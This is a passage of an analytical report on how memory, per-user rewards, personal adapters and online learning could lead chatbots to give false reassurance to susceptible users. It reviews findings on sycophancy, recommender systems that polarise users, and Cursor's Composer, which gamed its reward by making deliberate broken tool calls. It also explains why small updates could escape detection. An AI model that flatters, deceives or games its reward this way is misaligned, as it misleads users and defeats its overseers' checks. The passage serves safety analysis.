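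Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's chats raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. The full chats had much smaller effects on the first three models (12, 2 and 4 points), but raised Llama's rate by 25 points.

Much of this increase may have little to do with the individual user. The researchers gave the model an instruction to personalise the reply along with the profiles, and they suggest this instruction may have mattered more than the profiles' content. Unrelated synthetic conversations also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. Neither a student's gender or political views nor the model's understanding of the student's personality had a significant effect, but 38 students are too few to rule out a strong effect on a small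 group.

The content of the chats did matter in a second test, in which the students rated how closely explanations of political issues matched their own views. Having the chats available made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. Each one-point rise in the accuracy of that inference, on a scale from −2 to 2, went with a rise in similarity of 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, on a four-point scale.

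General agreement with users rose with context in most of the models, while political mirroring depended on what the context revealed about the user. Mirroring is closer to the behavior needed to target susceptible users, but an explanation that matches a student's politics isn't necessarily misleading. The study also didn't test whether training on ratings caused the mirroring.

The cue-swap test is easier to run on memory than on a long chat because the memory is a separate block of text. A developer could swap one user's memory for another's, both before and after training on ratings, and compare the replies. If the swap changed the replies more after training, that would be evidence that training had made them depend more on the user's profile.

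### Adapting to one user without retraining

Memory can also change how a chatbot treats a person while the policy stays the same. Let mₜ be the memory before chat cₜ, and let U be the rule that updates it. After the chat,

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, cₜ).

The same policy then draws its answer to the next message from π(y | mₜ₊₁, c). If the first café owner objects to a candid reply and the system records that he prefers encouragement, his next question may get a softer answer. This change requires only one reaction from one user, without a rating or a reward model.

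Bensal and colleagues found that a user's reaction to criticism can have a large effect on later sycophancy. They simulated users who held a mistaken moral view that the assistant criticised. When the users kept to their view, Mem0's memories led to sycophantic answers on 42.1% of later questions, compared with 6.9% when the users admitted the mistake. With MemOS, the rates were 31.0% and 5.8%.

However, a user who admits a mistake also changes the belief that the system stores. The experiment shows that the system adapts to what the user last claimed to believe, but not that it adapts to what the user liked. To test the effect of approval alone, the researchers would have to keep the belief the same and vary only whether the user thanked the assistant or complained.

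OpenAI doesn't list thumbs ratings among the sources for ChatGPT's memory, so approval would probably have to enter it through the user's words. People write complaints more often than praise, so memory might record the café owner's objections to candid answers more reliably than his pleasure at being reassured.

Ratings could still strengthen this kind of adaptation for everyone. Suppose most users reward a chatbot for following the preferences in its memory, such as a vegetarian diet or a liking for short answers. Training could then teach it a general rule to give people what its memory indicates they want. Under that rule, gameable users would receive false reassurance even if they were rare and had contributed few ratings.

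It is unclear whether models would learn such a broad rule. Pulipaka and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.25) between a model's failures to use helpful memories and its sycophancy failures, which suggests the two are partly separate. But most models had sycophancy failure rates so close to 100% that a stronger relation would have been hard to detect.

Reducing sycophancy without losing the benefits of memory also proved difficult. When the researchers inserted only memories that closely matched the question, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having another model choose the relevant memories left sycophancy almost unchanged.

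### Is memory necessary?

The laboratory variants without notes show that memory isn't necessary for targeting. A person who spends hours in one chat may reveal as much about themselves as a memory summary would contain.

But half the users in those variants were gameable. Memory could matter more when gameable users are rare and show it only through small remarks spread over many chats. Researchers could test this by making 2% of simulated users gameable, scattering such remarks across their earlier chats, and training one policy with a summary of those chats and another without it.

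## How per-user rewards and online learning change the signal

So far, all users of a chatbot have shared the same weights, and those weights have changed only every few weeks. A developer could make the training signal more specific to each user by giving each one a separate reward or a few separate weights. It could also use online learning, which updates the model from live use within hours or days, so that the signal reaches the model sooner.

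### A reward that depends on the user

A personalised reward model gives a reply the score R(x, y, u), where u is information about the user, such as a written profile or a record of past choices. False reassurance could then score high for the first café owner and low for the second, even if their current messages were identical.

Researchers at Meta built such a system for *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, using logs of real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model summarised each user's past conversations into a persona, a short description of that user's preferences. For each request, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 replies, a reward model scored them in light of the persona, and the best and worst became a training pair. Direct preference optimisation then trained the policy, which also received the persona, to increase

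σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)).

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the log-ratios for the better and the worse reply, with r defined as in the description of KTO. In a second version, the model rewrote replies that users had objected to, and the rewrite became the better reply in the pair.

An AI judge compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's original replies to 100 users. The model trained with persona-based rewards matched the user's persona better than ChatGPT did in 61.0% of comparisons, versus 52.7% for a model trained with the same method but without personas in the reward, and 38.2% before training. None of the main results measures deception. The closest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found that adding a matching profile to a model's input increased inappropriate agreement. But their users were synthetic, and they didn't train models for individual users.

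Meta's reward model wasn't trained on the reactions of the users it scored replies for. Its only information about each user came from the conversation and the persona, so it could favour false reassurance only if these suggested that the user had a taste for it. The preferences the researchers counted among 5,000 users were about style: level of expertise, length, tone and structure.

So far, reward models also use information about users poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that simply adding a user's profile made reward models less accurate. *Using Context Is Not Enough* found that models given a user's past comparisons failed to pick up which reply the user had preferred in each. It addresses this by storing those preferences in temporary weights for that user.

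A policy can also exploit a personalised reward without adapting to anyone. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy learned to add a short note naming the user's traits, which raised its score a lot but only slightly improved the reply. This works with every user, so it is closer to uniform sycophancy than to targeting susceptible users.

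### Weights for one user

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it cheap to give each user some separate weights. The developer leaves a large weight matrix W as it is and adds a small correction, called an adapter:

Wᵤ = W + BᵤAᵤ.

Aᵤ and Bᵤ are thin matrices trained for user u. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-4 adapter contains only 32,768.

*PLUME* (2026) describes a common procedure that trains one adapter on everyone's data and then another for each user. Storing millions of adapters is expensive, and an adapter trained on little data often overfits, learning accidental features of its few examples. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports the same problem with separate reward models. Its method instead trains a shared starting point, then adjusts it using a few comparisons from each user.

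Other methods share even more between users. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) uses the correction B · diag(zᵤ) · A, where all users share A and B. Each user has only a short list of numbers, zᵤ, which strengthens or weakens each of the shared directions, and a small network infers these numbers from the user's interactions. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) generates an adapter directly from a written profile, so a profile that described someone as dependent on the chatbot could change the weights before that person had rated anything.

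Generating each user's adapter with a network trained across users seems to work better than training each adapter separately. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compared both methods with a single adapter for everyone, using a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters. At rank 4, the generated adapters improved results for 77% of users, and the separately trained ones did so for 60%.

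Personal weights remove the need for a visible cue, one of the five conditions for targeting. Each account uses its own adapter, so π(f | x) can differ between two users even if x is identical.

They can also remove the averaging over users. In the worked example, that averaging meant a cue had to be 39 times as common among gameable users as among others. An adapter trained only on the first café owner's ratings would learn from his 50-point preference for false reassurance, with no ratings from other users to outweigh it.

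Williams and colleagues write in a footnote that they expect user-specific models to worsen the effects they studied, but they didn't test this. Both changes above support the prediction, as long as the developer has enough data on each user.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, responds to the objection that personalised models would be better at manipulating people. It argues that models built for majority preferences also manipulate people, by pushing them all towards the same norms, and that safeguards, transparency and user control make the risks of personalisation manageable. But user control offers little protection against targeting, because gameable users like the replies that mislead them.

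Personal weights make targeting easier to look for. A developer could run the same question through thousands of users' adapters and check whether the facts in the answer change. If users share the directions in A and B, the developer could also strengthen and weaken each direction in turn and make the same check. Neither test requires the developer to guess which cue might trigger a misleading reply.

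### One reaction in 33 days

Ratings from any one person arrive slowly. Suppose someone sends a chatbot 30 messages a day and reacts to one reply in 1,000, about the rate of heart reactions that Han and colleagues report for Meta AI. That person would react about once every 33 days (1,000 / 30 ≈ 33).

If one reply in 200 is misleading, this person reacts to a misleading reply once in 200,000 messages, or about every 18 years. By the earlier estimate, detecting a 50-point difference in approval takes about 11 ratings of each kind of reply. The table shows how long it would take to collect 11 ratings of misleading replies from this person with more frequent feedback signals.

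| Signal | Share of replies that receive it | Time to collect 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart or similar reaction | 0.1% | 200 years |
| Written correction or added detail | 26.5% | 9 months |
| Score for every reply | 100% | 10 weeks |

In Meta's ChatGPT logs, 26.5% of user messages repeated a request with some feedback. Many of these only refine the request, and a user who is happy with false reassurance has nothing to correct, so the nine-month estimate is optimistic.

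*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores nearly every chatbot reply. A second model rates each reply as good, bad or neither, based on the user's next message. If that message contains a correction, the second model also turns it into a hint, and training moves the chatbot towards what it would have written with the hint. The system updates the chatbot's weights after every 16 samples.

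They tested it with a simulated student, teaching assistant and teacher, who didn't state their preferences in their opening messages. The teacher, for example, wanted warm comments on homework. When the three users shared a model with 4 billion parameters, it learned to meet their preferences from its first reply after about 10 sessions. When each user had a separate copy, this took about 15. Each user had a different task (doing homework, grading it or commenting on it), which probably helped the shared model tell them apart. The researchers measured how quickly the model met each preference, not whether it deceived anyone, although the student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it.

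The method of Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, needs no score at all. After the user's next message o arrives, it compares how likely the model finds each word yᵢ of its earlier reply with and without knowing o:

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier words) ].

Training makes words with a positive Aᵢ more likely and words with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Suppose the first café owner answers a candid reply with "why is everyone so negative?" Given that message, the model would probably assign a lower probability to its own words about the expected loss, so training would make it less likely to write them next time.

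The researchers show that, under idealised assumptions, this maximises the reward of the user in the conversation. For a gameable user, that includes the reward from false reassurance. But a safety-trained model might keep its figures despite the complaint, in which case training would mostly change its tone. Training on 14,000 real conversations improved most scores on tests of instruction-following, writing and knowledge, but these tests didn't cover deception. The researchers tested personalisation only on simulated users.

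Cruder signals can be just as frequent. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that treats words such as "thanks" as approval and words such as "redo" as disapproval to learn which stored memories suit the user. Return visits can be recorded every day, but they don't show which reply brought the user back. Purchases are rarer but clearer signals. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes training on real shopping sessions that ended in a purchase, with the customer's profile included in the input and the reward based on the item purchased.

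The other solution is to pool data from similar users. If everyone's ratings have taught the model that one type of user rewards false reassurance, it only has to identify whether a new user belongs to that type. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) pools data this way. It infers a code for each user from a few choices and trains the policy to behave differently for different codes.

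In the worked example, a thumbs-up for false reassurance is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely from a gameable user as from another. Three such ratings multiply the odds that the user is gameable by about 91, more than the 39 required. Ratings of candid replies are much less informative, because a thumbs-down is only 1.5 times as likely from a gameable user and a thumbs-up is evidence against being gameable. Reaching 39 would take about 45 ratings of candid replies on average, or four years at one every 33 days. What people write reveals their type much sooner, so a personalised model would still depend mainly on cues in the text.

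### Products that update within hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two models that it updates this quickly. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

In simplified form, Tab's reward is 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so it is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. The model learned when to stay silent without a separate model to predict acceptance. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. A chatbot could learn when to give false reassurance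 in the same way, if the average reward for doing so is positive only with users who are likely enough to approve.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, Cursor's model for editing code on request. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs automated tests and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

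Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making a broken tool call on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Live training taught a deployed model to change its behaviour with the situation, which targeting also requires. But Composer was responding to difficult tasks rather than susceptible users, and it was exploiting flaws in Cursor's reward rules rather than in users' judgement.

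Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are hard to hide from real users, because people trying to get work done notice when a model fails them. This is a reasonable argument for code, which often fails soon after someone runs it, but it doesn't apply to a gameable user who is pleased with false reassurance. Cursor found the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate, which would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't intervened. A habit confined to 2% of users would barely change such an average.

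There is little public evidence that any general chat assistant learns this quickly. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, claims that xAI's Grok 4.20 improves every week based on real-world use. The claim is second-hand, and ordinary retraining could also produce weekly releases. Meta's researchers suggest using their persona method in a continuous loop with a deployed model, but they trained on a fixed dataset.

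### What faster updates change

With online learning, if a chatbot produces a new form of reassurance by chance, users can rate it within hours, and the next update can reinforce it.

More frequent updates don't by themselves make training stronger. In the earlier example of four updates, the first update (k = 5) raised false reassurance of plainly gameable users from 0.1% to 1.2%. If a developer split that update into 336 equal parts and released one every five hours for ten weeks, the rate would still end at 1.2%, as long as the rewards stayed the same.

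But fresh data make stronger training safer, because the developer can see how users react to each small change. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older model's data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose each five-hour update is a hundredth as strong as the old update (k = 0.05), instead of a 336th. After ten weeks, the total is k = 16.8, and the chatbot gives plainly gameable users false reassurance 82% of the time.

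No single update would look suspicious. The first would raise the rate from 0.1% to 0.1025%, far too small a change to detect by testing against the previous version, so comparisons with much older versions would matter even more. Five hours is also enough time for automated tests but not for people to read many conversations.

Faster updates don't make users rate more often either. In the earlier example with 200,000 comparisons a day, gameable users supplied 40 informative ones, or about eight per five-hour update. Cursor collects billions of tokens per cycle and still describes the signal as noisy. A chatbot that relied on occasional ratings would struggle to combine fast updates with personal weights, because fast updates need a lot of data in a short time and personal weights divide that data among users.

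Faster updates also don't speed up the discovery of harm. The first café owner can approve of false reassurance within a minute, but the café might take a year to fail. With a five-hour update cycle, his approval reaches training much sooner, but his regret could still take about a year.

### Recommender systems

Systems that recommend videos, posts or news often have user accounts and rapid updates. They also get a signal from almost everything they show, since each user either clicks or doesn't. Williams and colleagues cite two studies, both using simulated users, as evidence that such systems can acquire incentives to influence their users.

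In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023), Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a program to recommend political content to simulated users. It learned to polarise them with early recommendations because it could then please them more reliably with later ones. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues studied the incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. In their simulations, recommenders could avoid manipulative behaviour and still generate engagement if training kept changes in preferences within limits considered safe.

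These recommenders received rewards over many steps, so changing a user early could increase later rewards. Training a chatbot on ratings of single replies doesn't create that incentive. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They blame their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. The recommender results would become more relevant to chatbots if developers rewarded a model for keeping each user over weeks or months.

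### Limits on one user's influence

User-level differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a trained model. A training method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one user's data, and any set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Developers usually provide this protection by capping each user's contribution to an update and adding random noise.

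The cap would reduce the extra influence of users who rate often. The cap and the noise would also make it hard for one person to train a shared model to misbehave only with that person's profile, a possibility that Williams and colleagues raise.

Capping each person's influence on an update and adding noise don't prevent the model from learning about a type of user. Suppose 100,000 people contribute to an update, each can move a given weight by at most 1 unit, and the noise has a standard deviation of 100 units. The noise hides any one person's contribution. But if 2,000 gameable users each push the weight 1 unit in the same direction in conversations with the same cue, their combined push is 2,000 units, or 20 times the noise's standard deviation.

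Differential privacy's formal guarantee weakens in the same way as the group grows. For n users, ε becomes nε, so a limit that is strict for one person is too loose to be useful for 2,000. The method is designed this way so that analysts can learn about a population without learning about any individual in it.

Differential privacy offers even less protection when users have their own adapters. The developer could apply it only to the shared weights, because an adapter that barely depended on its user's data would be useless. A more direct approach would be to limit how far each adapter can move the chatbot's behaviour from the shared model's. The limit would have to be very tight, because small changes in the probability of each word multiply into a very large change over a whole reply. A limit that tight would also prevent most harmless personalisation.
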